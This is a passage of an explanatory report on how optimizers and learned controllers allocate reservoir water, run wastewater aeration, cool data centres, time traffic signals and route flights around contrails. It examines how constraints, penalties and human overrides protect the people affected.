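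Other dams are further behind. Prado Dam in southern California has operated this way since February 2025 under special permission from the Corps, according to *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* by CW3E, a weather research centre at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. Two large reservoirs in northern California, Oroville and New Bullards Bar, have been assessed favourably but need new manuals before they can do the same, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service.

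In simulation, some learned agents choose water releases themselves. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a training benchmark, rewards an agent for meeting daily demand and preventing overflows. *MARLIN* (2025) also includes a minimum flow for the river and gives flood risk more weight where people live.

Wastewater plants have gone much further towards closed-loop control. *Green AI in Industry* (Abitbol, Aghion and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that the French start-up Purecontrol built for plants run by the water company Veolia. The system forecasts incoming pollution, calculates when and how hard to aerate the sewage, and sends the settings to the equipment. Eastern Municipal Water District in California has also automated its aeration with AI, according to its supplier, Rockwell Automation.

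Utilities also use software to schedule pumps and find leaks. Pump schedules usually come from fixed rules or a conventional optimizer, sometimes with a learned forecast of demand. Leak-detection software compares the flow into a neighbourhood with the flow it predicts and flags the difference. A crew then decides where to dig. In Flint, Michigan, a learned model also guided the search for lead pipes.

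| Where | Decision | Who or what makes it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mendocino, California | Water kept in flood space | A manager, using forecasts | In the manual since October 2025 |
| Prado Dam, California | Water kept behind the dam | Operators, using forecasts | In use under special permission |
| Veolia plants, France | Aeration | Learned models and an optimizer | In service |
| Severn Trent's Strongford works, England | Treatment settings | Operators, advised by a simulation of the plant | Early stage, according to its supplier Xylem |
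| Nansemond plant, Virginia | Aeration | Feedback from an ammonia sensor, as Bott (2026) describes | In service |
| *MARLIN* and *Gym4ReaL* | Reservoir releases | Learned agents | Simulation |

### How a dam operator decides what to release

Engineers divide a reservoir into zones. The bottom zone holds water below the outlets, which cannot flow out. The water supply pool sits above it and serves cities, farms and fish. The flood pool is above that, and operators keep it empty so that it can hold stormwater. Lake Mendocino holds 116,500 acre-feet when full (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres). In winter the supply pool ends at 68,400 acre-feet, so 41 percent of the lake's capacity stays empty. The boundary rises in spring, when big storms become less likely.

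The operator calculates tomorrow's storage as today's storage plus inflow, minus releases and evaporation. The zone determines who decides how much to release. While Lake Mendocino is in its supply pool, the local utility, Sonoma Water, decides. Once the water rises into the flood pool, the Corps takes over, and its old manual required managers to release the extra water even if no storm was coming.

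The new manual lets managers keep up to 11,650 acre-feet of water when forecasts indicate that this is safe. If a storm is forecast, they need two days to release that water, which then takes another one to three days to pass Guerneville, a flood-prone town downstream. Talbot and Yeates conclude that forecasts of heavy rain have to be good three to five days ahead. In the 2025 water year, managers emptied flood space in advance five times.

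A wrong forecast harms different people depending on how it is wrong. If a predicted storm doesn't arrive, the water released to make room for it is gone, and the lake may run short in summer. If an unexpected storm arrives, the lake has room for about 36,000 acre-feet instead of 48,000, and the people of Guerneville bear the extra flood risk. When to act on a rain forecast was also at issue after the 2011 flood below Wivenhoe Dam in Australia.

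The method has worked well so far. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025) reports that it stored 19 percent more water in 2020, the third-driest year in a 127-year record. In April 2026 the lake held 84,000 acre-feet. It would otherwise have held less than 68,000, according to a Sonoma Water engineer cited in The Ukiah Daily Journal's *Less rain, more storage* (2026). Talbot and Yeates value the extra water from the lakes in the programme at $124.8 million since 2020, compared with $93.4 million spent on research. Their valuation covers only water supply and leaves out fish and any change in flood risk. The method may also work less well outside the western states, where rain forecasts are most skilful. Forecasts are weaker in the centre and southeast of the country, where thunderstorms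 and tropical weather matter more.

The release must also meet a minimum called the environmental flow, the water left in a river to keep its ecosystem alive. Below Lake Mendocino, this flow supports threatened salmon and steelhead trout. It is formally a hard constraint, but Sonoma Water can petition to lower it temporarily. Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reports that the agency has relied on such petitions in recent years, partly to save stored water for fish later in the year. The minimum is therefore about as soft as a line limit on the Texas grid, but officials relax it case by case instead of capping its price.

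A cautious forecast can also favour one side. On the Trinity River, also in California, managers base the size of late-winter environmental releases on a deliberately low estimate of inflow, according to the Trinity River Restoration Program's *Water Year 2026* (2026). This protects the water in storage, but in most years it gives the river less than a median forecast would, at least until the next monthly update.

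The remaining water goes to users, whom the law in much of the western United States ranks by seniority. The holder of the oldest right gets its full amount before the next holder gets any. A shortage therefore falls first on the newest rights, regardless of who needs the water most.

### How an average hides a shortage

Water engineers describe shortages with three standard measures. Reliability is the share of periods in which supply met demand. Resilience is the chance that a failing system recovers in the next period, so if failures last four months on average, monthly resilience is one quarter. Vulnerability is the size of the shortage when one occurs.

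Suppose a system delivers 1,000 units of water a month for ten years, 995 to a city and 5 to a village. During one drought, the village gets nothing for three months. The system still delivers 99.99 percent of the water people want over the ten years, and its worst monthly shortage is only half a percent. The village's reliability is 97.5 percent, its resilience is one third and its vulnerability is 100 percent. If the utility had instead cut everyone's supply by 2 percent for those three months, the total shortage would have been four times as large, but nobody would have gone without water.

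Engineers can avoid this by calculating the measures separately for each user and limiting the worst one. But somebody has to decide who counts as a separate user. If a village is counted as part of a larger supply district, the measures only show the average for the whole district.

### Dividing 100 units of water

Suppose a planner has 100 units of water to allocate. A city wants 40, worth $5 each, and farms want 80, worth $1 each. A river needs 10 and a village needs 5, but neither use has a price. An optimizer that maximizes income gives 40 units to the city and 60 to the farms, for $260, and leaves nothing for the river or the village.

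Guaranteeing the river and the village their 15 units takes that water from the farms and lowers income by under 6 percent, to $245. The shadow price of each guarantee is $1 per unit, the value of the farm water it displaces. A penalty of $3 for each unit that the river or the village lacks gives the same allocation.

The two rules come apart in a drought:

| Water available | Rule | City | Farms | River and village | Income |
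|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No protection | 40 | 60 | 0 | $260 |
| 100 | $3 penalty, or guarantee | 40 | 45 | 15 | $245 |
| 50 | No protection | 40 | 10 | 0 | $210 |
| 50 | $3 penalty | 40 | 0 | 10 | $200 |
| 50 | Guarantee | 35 | 0 | 15 | $175 |
| 40 | No protection, or $3 penalty | 40 | 0 | 0 | $200 |
| 40 | Guarantee | 25 | 0 | 15 | $125 |

With 50 units left, the guarantee starts to take water from the city, and its shadow price jumps from $1 to $5. The penalty is lower than that, so an optimizer using the penalty instead leaves the river and the village 5 units short between them. The penalty is the same for both, so the objective doesn't determine which goes short, and the village could lose all its water. With 40 units left, the penalty protects neither. A penalty set in an ordinary year can therefore fail in the years that worry people most. A guarantee holds until fewer than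 15 units remain, but the city may find the cost hard to accept.

Allocating water by legal priority would change the result. If the farms hold the oldest rights, they take 80 units and the city gets 20, for an income of $180. The city could then pay farmers for another 20 units, and both would gain. The river and the village would still get nothing unless the law gave them their own rights.

### Leaving the choice to people

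Multi-objective optimization keeps the goals separate, so no one has to fix a price in advance. The program returns the Pareto front, the set of plans in which no goal can improve without making another worse, and people choose from it. If the only goals in the 100-unit example are river flow and income, the program can require a flow of 0 units, then 1, and so on up to 10, and find the highest income each time. Income falls from $260 at 0 units to $250 at 10. The program discards a plan that gives the river 10 units, the farms 60 and the city 30, because it earns $210 and another plan earns $250 with the same river flow.

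Sultana, Rizvi and Wadhawan (2026), in *A Multiobjective Water Allocation Model for Economic Efficiency and Environmental Sustainability*, modeled a more realistic case in a dry farming region of Bangladesh. A conventional solver chose the area planted with each of nine crops and the monthly flow left in the river. They first ran it with one goal at a time to find the ends of the front. The river's shortfall is how far its flow fell below a monthly target, and the last column shows the sum of monthly pumping.

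| Year | Only goal | Net benefit (billion taka) | River's shortfall (gigalitres) | Groundwater pumped (gigalitres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Profit | 26.7 | 195 | 475 |
| Dry | River | 17.2 | 40 | 499 |
| Average | Profit | 26.8 | 452 | 30 |
| Average | River | 17.1 | 0 | 378 |
| Wet | Profit | 26.8 | 0 | 247 |
| Wet | River | 16.7 | 0 | 279 |

In the dry year, the profit plan leaves no water for the river from November to May. The 36 percent loss of net benefit under the river plan exaggerates the tradeoff, because that plan gives no weight to profit and so includes only the minimum area of every crop. In the wet year, the river plan earns 38 percent less than the profit plan with no added benefit to the river, so a multi-objective program would discard it.

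The shortfall volume is an odd measure of harm. Under the profit plan, it is more than twice as large in the average year as in the dry one, although the river gets no water for two months in the average year and seven in the dry year. This is because the dry-season target equals the whole inflow, so the shortfall can't be as large when a dry year reduces that inflow. An earlier study, *A Multiobjective Optimization Framework for Irrigation Water Allocation* (2025), used a fixed target of 100 gigalitres a month, and its profit plan gave the river nothing all year.

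The effect on groundwater is more worrying. In the average year, protecting the river raises pumping from 30 to 378 gigalitres, in a region where Sultana and colleagues describe widespread groundwater depletion. The model limits pumping to 500 gigalitres a year and charges 100,000 taka per gigalitre. At that price, all 378 gigalitres cost about 0.2 percent of the year's net benefit, so the charge does almost nothing to limit pumping below the cap. The model's list of best compromises reflects only the goals included in it, so it can leave out harms such as groundwater depletion.

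Choosing from the list also matters more than it may seem. CW3E describes a 2026 study of forecast-based release policies, with results for Oroville, in which the choice of weight often affected performance more than the type of policy did.

### Cheaper pumping

A utility can easily save on pumping by lowering the pressure or by pumping at a better time of day. The energy needed to pump a cubic metre of water is proportional to the height it is lifted plus the pressure left at the other end, measured in metres. Suppose a pump supplies enough pressure to lift water 35 metres above the valley where most of a town lives. A house on a hill 20 metres up has 15 metres of pressure left, ignoring friction in the pipes. If the utility cuts the pump's pressure by a fifth, it saves about a fifth of the energy, and the valley still has 28 metres. The house on the hill loses almost half its pressure and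 is left with 8 metres, but the town's average barely shows this because most people live in the valley. Very low pressure can also let dirty groundwater into leaking pipes.

A utility that fills its tanks at night, when electricity is cheap, and drains them by day may store water for longer, which gives the chlorine that disinfects it more time to decay. The concentration falls roughly as C = C₀e^(−kt), where C₀ is the starting concentration, k the decay rate and t the time. With 0.6 milligrams per litre at the start and a decay rate of 0.5 per day, water that takes a day and a half to reach the last street arrives with 0.28 milligrams per litre. If the new schedule adds a day, it arrives with 0.17. A utility that requires 0.2 everywhere would then miss its standard in that street, even though the water near the treatment plant is as good as before.

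A scheduler can treat both effects as hard constraints by setting a minimum pressure and a maximum water age at every point in the network. It then has to estimate these values with a model of the pipes, because few streets have a sensor.

### Cheaper aeration

In a wastewater plant, bacteria use oxygen to turn ammonium, which is harmful to fish, into nitrate. Other bacteria then turn the nitrate into harmless nitrogen gas, but they need water with very little oxygen. Both steps can release nitrous oxide, which has about 265 times the warming effect of the same mass of carbon dioxide. Blowing air into the tanks uses more than half of a typical plant's electricity, so operators have a reason to blow less, but if they blow too little, ammonium reaches the river.

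The best measurements come from Abitbol and colleagues, who followed 164 Veolia plants from 2022 to 2025 and compared those that had switched to AI with those that had not yet switched. The AI system minimizes the cost of electricity within limits on the quality of the treated water. Full-time use cut electricity consumption by 5.4 percent and its cost by 8.2 percent. Ammonium in the treated water fell by 0.29 milligrams per litre from a baseline of 1.73, and the odds that a plant met its ammonium limit rose by 79 percent. The older control system reacted only after the pollution had arrived, so it wasted air on quiet days and still fell behind during surges.

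The AI was off 42 percent of the time after installation. Plant managers had withdrawn permission in almost half of those hours, and Purecontrol's staff had taken over in another quarter, so people at these plants evidently use their power to override the system. The reported savings held up when Abitbol and colleagues excluded the weeks with many such interruptions.

Quality limits restrict how far a controller can cut costs in wastewater treatment. *Predictive control of wastewater treatment plants as energy-autonomous water resource recovery facilities* (2025) reports simulations in which a controller found progressively cheaper strategies as researchers relaxed the limits.

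Nitrous oxide had no such limit in the Veolia study, and the reported 6 percent cut in carbon emissions covers only electricity. That cut is about 1.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per plant per year, partly because French electricity is low in carbon. An extra 4.5 kilograms of nitrous oxide would cancel it. For a plant that emits one tonne of nitrous oxide a year, that is a rise of less than half a percent. The study left out nitrous oxide emissions, which may well have fallen, so the net effect on the climate is unknown.

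No simple rule predicts whether a change in aeration will raise or lower nitrous oxide emissions. In a simulation of a real plant, Boiocchi and Bertanza (2022) found that a controller based on ammonia met the legal limit and used less energy than a fixed oxygen level, but increased nitrous oxide. *Tracing N2O formation in full-scale wastewater treatment with natural abundance isotopes* found that full aeration increased emissions at a working plant. A review, *Nitrous Oxide Emission from Full-Scale Anammox-Driven Wastewater Treatment Systems*, cites a plant where controlling oxygen cut one source of the gas by 35 percent. Emissions also vary widely between plants, and DANVA, the Danish water utilities' association, gives a range from 0 to 14.6 percent of the incoming nitrogen.

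Learned models can make the problem worse by leading operators to choose the riskiest savings. Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic (2026), in *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins*, tested 27 low-oxygen settings on a standard simulated plant. The settings that stayed within the nitrous oxide limit saved a median of 2.4 percent of aeration energy, while those that broke it saved up to 7 percent. Their learned model approved 15 of the 17 settings that broke the limit, so an optimizer that picked the biggest saving among the approved settings could easily choose one that breaks it.

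They then added a check that simulates the same plan a second time, split at moments such as a change in aeration or a surge of sewage, and rejects the plan if the two runs differ on whether it is safe. In a larger test, the check caught about half of the wrongly approved plans (93 of 187).

Measuring nitrous oxide directly is a more promising remedy. At the Beaurade plant in Rennes, sensors in the tanks feed a model of nitrous oxide risk, and Purecontrol's software adjusts the aeration every minute. The local authority chooses whether the software prioritises cost or greenhouse gases. *Cutting Wastewater GHGs*, by Isle Utilities, which ran the trial programme, reports electricity savings of about 20 percent and almost 25,000 tonnes of avoided emissions in carbon dioxide equivalent. It doesn't give a separate figure for nitrous oxide, but that must account for most of the reduction because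 France's electricity is so low in carbon.

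## How do tools that cut energy use and emissions protect people?

Cooling controllers protect people and equipment mainly by discarding settings that seem likely to break a limit, such as a maximum temperature. Traffic signals give pedestrians a minimum time to cross, and dispatchers can refuse a route that flight-planning software suggests. These protections mostly cover safety and comfort where the tool operates, and rarely cover effects elsewhere, such as water taken from a river, traffic sent down a side street or smoke from a distant power plant.

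### A cooling controller for two sites

The best-documented example is a learned controller that DeepMind and Google tested with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building controls. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes live tests at a university campus and at a site with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

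At both sites, a central plant cools water and pumps it through the buildings. Chillers take heat out of the water, and cooling towers outside release that heat by evaporation. Every five minutes, the controller chose up to 12 settings, such as the temperature of the water leaving each chiller and the number of pumps in use. Its objective was to minimize the plant's energy use.

The occupants' needs entered as limits. There were 59 limits on the settings themselves, which the controller could guarantee by never proposing a setting outside them. Another 24 applied to sensor readings, such as the temperature of the water going to the buildings. The controller could only predict those, so it made each decision in four steps:

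1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that met the 59 limits.
2. Ten neural networks predicted 25 numbers for each combination. One was the plant's energy use over the next 15 minutes, and the other 24 were the highest or lowest values that the limited readings would reach.
3. For each reading with an upper limit, the controller averaged the ten predictions and added their standard deviation, which measures how much the networks disagreed. It discarded every combination for which this total was over the limit.
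4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a similar allowance for disagreement.

Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45°F (7°C). A combination with a predicted temperature of 44.4°F and a standard deviation of 0.3°F passes, because the two add up to 44.7°F. The controller rejects one with a prediction of 44.2°F and a standard deviation of 1.0°F, because they add up to 45.2°F. Its predicted temperature is lower, but the networks' predictions vary more.

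This margin is fairly thin. If the real errors followed a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, a combination exactly at the edge would still break the limit about 16 percent of the time. Saving energy also tends to push the controller towards that edge, because warmer water takes less energy to produce. In 5 percent of its decisions, or about 14 a day, the controller tried a promising combination with uncertain results, in order to learn from it. These experiments had to pass the same filter.

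The team measured the savings by alternating daily between the learned controller and Trane's rule-based one for three months at each site. They left out the first two hours after every switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The learned controller used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other. Trane's rules had already been tuned for the project, so an ordinary plant might save more. The savings were smallest in hot weather and at high demand, when the equipment runs near capacity and there is little left to optimize.

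The evidence on comfort is less direct. Luo and colleagues infer that occupants stayed comfortable because the controller stayed within the managers' limits about as often as Trane's rules did. Both the controller and the rules sometimes broke limits that were too tight. Keeping the plant's sensor readings within limits doesn't guarantee comfort in every room. A flat at the far end of the pipes could be too warm even if the water left the plant at the right temperature.

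### Why the team used limits instead of prices

The managers could tolerate small violations of the sensor limits, so penalizing violations would normally make sense. But the team found it very hard to get penalty values from anyone. A manager can tell when something is wrong, but has probably never had to decide how many kilowatt-hours justify one degree of warmer water for ten minutes. With 24 limited readings, the team would have needed 24 such values. The team also couldn't guarantee that the readings would stay within the limits, because they depended partly on the weather. It therefore settled for a filter that keeps the readings within the limits whenever its predictions are correct.

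The managers had never written down their limits so precisely before, and the first list contained mistakes. The team found some when contradictory limits left the controller with no settings to choose from. It found others by comparing the controller's decisions with those made under Trane's rules. Several times, Trane's rules had led to a sensible action that the controller was not allowed to take, so the team and Trane relaxed the limit.

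Both methods are good at finding limits that are too strict, but they don't reliably find missing ones. When a limit is missing, the controller still has settings to choose from and its energy figures may look excellent, so somebody has to notice the harm itself.

To avoid wearing out the chillers, the plant could not switch them on and off more than once every two hours, but the learned model predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The team therefore wrote a fixed rule for the number of chillers running and left the other settings to the model.

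A more serious problem was that the prediction networks at first ignored some settings. Trane's rules had rarely varied those settings, so networks trained on the plant's old records learned to predict from the weather and demand alone. Such a network can have a small average error and still fail to filter out dangerous settings, because it predicts nearly the same reading for them as for safe ones. The team caught this by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the predictions changed as engineers expected. It then selected the inputs more carefully and trained the networks only on data from the learned controller's own operation.

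The controller also learned to work around a faulty sensor. The chillers' own thermometers read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, so the controller set a chiller to 47°F to get supply water at the 45°F limit. This saved energy without breaking the limit, but it made the protection depend on the supply thermometer. If the supply thermometer had been the faulty one, the buildings would have received water warmer than the limit allowed.

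Trane's rules remained as a backup. A plant operator had to flip a switch before the learned controller could take over. Either company could turn the controller off manually, and Trane then had to flip the switch again to restart it. Control also returned to the rules automatically if the controller broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or produced no settings.

### Google's data-centre controller and what followed

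The two-site controller was based on one that Google already used in its data centres. Google's first cooling AI, which Evans and Gao announced in *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%* (2016), was an advisory system. Operators complained that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort, so Google moved to closed-loop control. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, list eight safeguards:

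| Safeguard | How it works |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimates | The software drops actions it has little confidence in |
| Two-layer verification | The cloud software and the local control system each check an action against their own limits |
| Constant communication | The cloud software stays in contact with the equipment |
| Continuous monitoring | The system watches for broken limits |
| Automatic failover | The system returns to a neutral state if the AI breaks a limit |
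| Smooth transfer | The handover avoids sudden changes to the equipment |
| Backup rules | Conventional rules run the plant when the AI is off |
| Human override | Operators can take over at any time |

Google also restricted the controller to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result. Gamble and Gao reported average savings of around 30 percent after nine months, up from 12 percent at launch. They compared these months with the data centres' past performance, so the figure is harder to interpret than one from alternate-day tests. The safeguards mainly protect the servers, and the published description includes no limit on water use.

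Learned cooling control has spread since then. Uptime Institute (2025), a research and advisory firm for data centres, says Google and Meta use it in live operation. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a pilot, begun in 2021, in which a learned model directly set the airflow to the servers. The company trained the model in a physics-based simulator so that its early mistakes could not overheat real equipment. The pilot used 20 percent less energy for supply fans and 4 percent less water, and temperatures stayed within the required range. Meta's *Closed Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) reports that the company has since extended the method to its air-cooled data centres.

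Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a controller on records from a working data centre. It set the fan speeds and water valves of the cooling units in closed-loop control, and it used penalties where the two-site controller used a filter. For each temperature sensor, the penalty is proportional to

ln(1 + exp(T − ρ))

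where T is the temperature and ρ is the limit. The expression equals 0.05 at three degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 3.05 at three degrees above it. The controller therefore has a small reason to keep its distance from the limit and a much larger one to return below it.

The controller saved 14 to 21 percent of cooling energy and broke no limits in 2,000 hours of tests. That is encouraging, but 2,000 hours is less than three months. If violations occurred independently at a constant rate of about 13 a year, a test this long would still have a one in twenty chance of recording none.

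Some evidence suggests that penalties alone are the weaker method. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a system that first imitates an existing controller and then has its unsafe actions corrected before they reach the equipment. This system had far fewer temperature violations than one that relied on penalties, and still saved substantial power.

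These percentages are poor predictors of what another operator would save. Some cover only fans and others the whole cooling plant, and the baselines range from well-tuned rules to a site's own past performance. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always directly comparable and may reveal little about other facilities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) also describes reinforcement learning as brittle and reliant on accurate simulators, which most buildings lack.

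### Electricity against water

A data centre can save electricity by evaporating water. Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, explain that evaporation can cool water to the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. On a dry day this can be far below the air temperature. A dry cooler, which works like a car radiator, cannot cool below the air temperature, so in hot weather the plant may have to run its chillers harder.

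Suppose a hall of servers gives off 10 MWh of heat in one hot hour. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 0.68 kWh, so removing all the heat this way takes about 15,000 litres. If evaporative cooling uses 1 MWh of electricity and dry cooling uses 2 MWh, dry cooling saves that water but uses an extra 1 MWh. At $100 per MWh, an optimizer that minimizes cost would choose dry cooling only if water cost more than about $6.70 per cubic metre.

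The power plant that supplies the extra electricity may use water too. If it evaporates 2 litres per kilowatt-hour, the dry plant's net saving falls to 13,000 litres, and some of the water use moves to another river. The right choice also changes with conditions, so a fixed water price can't handle both droughts and power shortages well. In a drought, saving the water may matter more than saving the megawatt-hour. In a power shortage, using that megawatt-hour could deprive other customers of electricity that ERCOT values at $35,000 for planning purposes.

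Some changes save both electricity and water. In Meta's air-cooled halls, moving less air cuts fan energy and leaves less air to cool and humidify with water. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of fan speed, so a 20 percent cut in fan energy requires moving only about 7 percent less air. This helps explain why the pilot saved much less water than electricity.

The engineers who design the building make the larger choice between evaporative and dry cooling. According to Meta, most of its newest AI data centres pump a sealed loop of water and glycol past the chips, and a typical one with dry coolers uses less water in a year than a couple of full-service restaurants. Much of that saving comes from the dry coolers, because the sealed loop only carries heat away from the chips, and a cooling tower would still evaporate water to remove that heat. The restaurant comparison leaves out the extra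 electricity that dry coolers need on hot days.

### Traffic signals and side streets

Many traffic signals follow preset timing plans, or fixed rules that extend a green light while detectors register approaching cars. An optimizer can choose the timings instead, with or without a learned forecast of traffic. Optimizers commonly aim to minimize total vehicle delay, which also tends to reduce fuel use because cars burn fuel while idling and when speeding up again after a stop.

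Suppose a main road carries 1,200 vehicles an hour and a side street carries 100. Doubling the signal's cycle from 60 to 120 seconds would save each driver on the main road 3 seconds and delay each driver on the side street by 25. In total, drivers on the main road would save 3,600 seconds an hour and those on the side street would lose 2,500, so the optimizer makes the change.

That sum doesn't include pedestrians. If they arrive at random and can start crossing during g seconds of a cycle that lasts C seconds, their average wait is (C − g)²/2C. When g is 10 seconds, the longer cycle raises the wait from 21 seconds to 50. If 200 people cross every hour, their total wait grows by about 5,900 seconds an hour, which is more time than the drivers on the main road save. Some pedestrians will also get tired of waiting and cross on red, where they could be hit.

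Traffic signals protect pedestrians with a minimum crossing time that the software cannot shorten. American engineers commonly assume a walking speed of 3.5 feet (1.07 metres) per second, which gives a person about 20 seconds to cross a 21-metre road. Someone who walks at 0.8 metres per second still has 5 metres to go when the time runs out. A slower assumed speed would protect that person better, and a maximum waiting time would protect both pedestrians and drivers on the side street. Engineers could also count people instead of vehicles, so that a bus with 40 passengers counts for more than a car with one.

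Navigation apps can cause a similar problem. They are advisory, because drivers decide whether to follow the route, but the people who live along it have no say. Suppose a motorway is congested and an app sends 300 cars an hour down a residential street that normally carries 50. If each driver saves a minute, drivers save a total of five hours every hour, while the street carries seven times its usual traffic. An objective based on travel time or fuel includes the saving but not the noise or the risk to children.

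A city can change the result without access to the app's software. A ban on turning into the street works like a hard constraint if the app's map includes the ban. Speed bumps work more like a penalty. They slow the route but leave it available, so the app will still send cars over them if the motorway gets congested enough.

### Contrails against fuel

Aircraft leave long-lasting contrails when they fly through air that is cold and humid enough for ice crystals to form around the soot in their exhaust. These clouds trap heat, and the research organization Contrails.org estimates that they account for 1 to 2 percent of global warming (cited in McDermott, 2026, *The UK and Google are testing changes to flight paths*). A plane can often avoid the humid layer by changing altitude, but this may take extra fuel.

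*Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (Sankar, Dean and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on American Airlines flights from the United States to Europe between January and May 2025. A learned model forecast where contrails would form. Flight-planning software, a conventional path-finding optimizer, then added a contrail penalty to the cost of fuel, delays and overflight charges. A dispatcher saw the resulting plan beside the usual ones and chose which to send to the pilots.

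The software's penalty for contrails was $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that expresses their warming as an amount of carbon dioxide. If jet fuel costs $800 a tonne, the software chooses a detour that burns an extra tonne only if it avoids contrails equivalent to at least 16 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Burning that fuel emits about 3.2 tonnes, so each detour should prevent at least five times as much warming as it causes. That ratio depends on how researchers convert contrail warming to carbon dioxide, which they are still studying. Contrails last for hours and carbon dioxide for centuries, so the result varies greatly with the period over which researchers count the warming.

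The team assigned routes at random to the treatment or the control group and measured contrails by satellite after the trial:

| Group | Flights | Fewer contrails than control | Difference in fuel use |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eligible flights | 1,232 | 11.6% | −0.55% |
| Dispatcher chose the contrail plan | 190 | 29.5% | +0.30% |
| Pilots also flew it as planned | 112 | 62.0% | +0.02% |

The 11.6 percent figure is the best estimate of what the programme achieved because it includes the flights whose dispatchers ignored the new plan. The 62 percent figure may partly reflect easier flights, since dispatchers used the contrail plans less when they were busy, and bad weather may have made them busier. Sankar and colleagues predicted a 49 percent reduction when they compared the same 112 flights with the plans those flights would otherwise have followed.

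The trial was too small to detect the increase in fuel use that Google expects. For the 112 flights, the confidence interval runs from 1.17 percent less fuel to 1.16 percent more. According to PYMNTS's *Google and American Airlines Use AI to Reduce Contrails 62%*, Google estimates that fuel use would rise by 0.3 percent across the airline's fleet, and that the climate benefit would be 20 times the warming from the extra fuel.

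Simulations suggest that flights can avoid some of the heating from contrails with very little extra fuel. In *Impact of Forecast Stability on Navigational Contrail Avoidance* (2025), changing altitude removed 86 percent of the contrails' heating effect for 0.33 percent more fuel. When the contrail penalty was a thousand times smaller, flights still avoided over 33 percent of the effect for less than 0.01 percent more fuel. An airline could therefore start with a small penalty and still get a substantial part of the benefit.

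The dispatchers protected passengers by putting safety first, then efficiency and then contrails. Some of them rejected contrail-avoidance plans because of turbulence or because the plane would have to descend and climb again in mid-flight. But their display showed the contrail regions only from above, so they could not see which altitudes to avoid. In two or three cases, a dispatcher adjusted a contrail-avoidance plan and sent the flight through a contrail region.

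The team also set the contrail forecast to zero east of 30°W, beyond the area where the trial's satellite could check the results. Any contrail that a changed route caused further east was therefore missing from both the optimization and the final figures. Contrails can cool the planet by day because they reflect sunlight, so the team avoided another side effect by giving most weight in the penalty to those that would last through the night.

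American Airlines has not yet made contrail avoidance part of its routine planning, according to Newser's *American Airlines Now Using AI to Keep Climate Honest*. In a British trial called Operation Blue Skies, air traffic controllers will use Google's forecasts over two winters to tell some flights over the northeastern Atlantic to change altitude by up to 2,000 feet. This could avoid the low uptake in the American trial, because it doesn't depend on dispatchers volunteering. McDermott reports that about 10,000 flights will pass through the area on the test days and hundreds will change course. The programme costs £5 million, of which the UK's Department for Transport is paying £2.65 million, according to the University of Cambridge's *Operation Blue Skies takes off* (2026).

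### How a reported saving can raise emissions

Tools that cut or shift electricity use usually report a reduction in emissions, and the size of that reduction depends on the emission rate used to calculate it. The average rate is the grid's total emissions divided by the total electricity it generates. The marginal rate is the change in emissions when demand changes by one megawatt-hour, and it depends on which power plant adjusts its output in response.

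The two rates can rank the same actions in opposite order. Suppose a grid produces 10,000 MWh an hour. At noon, solar panels supply 9,000 MWh and a coal plant that emits one tonne per MWh supplies the other 1,000. At night, gas plants that emit 0.4 tonnes per MWh supply everything. The solar panels already produce all they can, so the coal plant has to meet any extra demand at noon.

A university can make its chilled water at night or at noon, and its software moves 100 MWh of demand to noon because the grid looks cleaner then:

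| Rate used | Night | Noon | Effect of moving 100 MWh to noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.4 tonnes per MWh | 0.1 tonnes per MWh | 30 tonnes less |
| Marginal | 0.4 tonnes per MWh | 1.0 tonnes per MWh | 60 tonnes more |

The university reports a saving of 30 tonnes, but the grid emits 60 tonnes more. The smoke also shifts from people living near the gas plants to people living near the coal plant. If the grid instead had so much solar power at noon that operators were switching off panels, the marginal emissions rate would be zero and the same move would save 40 tonnes.

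Average rates are useful for dividing responsibility because customers' shares add up to the grid's total, but they are a poor guide to the effect of a single decision. Short-term marginal rates can also mislead. If thousands of buildings permanently moved their demand to noon, investors might build more solar panels to serve them, and the coal plant would supply less of that demand. A legal cap on emissions can also offset the savings, since a power company that burns less can sell its unused permits to one that burns more.

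Nobody can measure a marginal emissions rate directly, because that would require observing the same hour with and without the extra demand. Analysts have to estimate which plant would have responded. To check a claimed saving, an operator needs to know how the software made that estimate and how many megawatt-hours it moved.

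## What harms have been documented, and what caused them?

Official inquiries and court rulings on grids and reservoirs mostly describe failures of fixed rules, incomplete lists and human judgement, and rarely mention learned models. But a learned model was central to the search for lead pipes in Flint, Michigan, and residents were worse off when the city stopped following it. The grid and reservoir cases still matter for automation because an optimizer that took over the same decisions would start with the same lists, limits and priorities.

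### Thermostats that customers could not change

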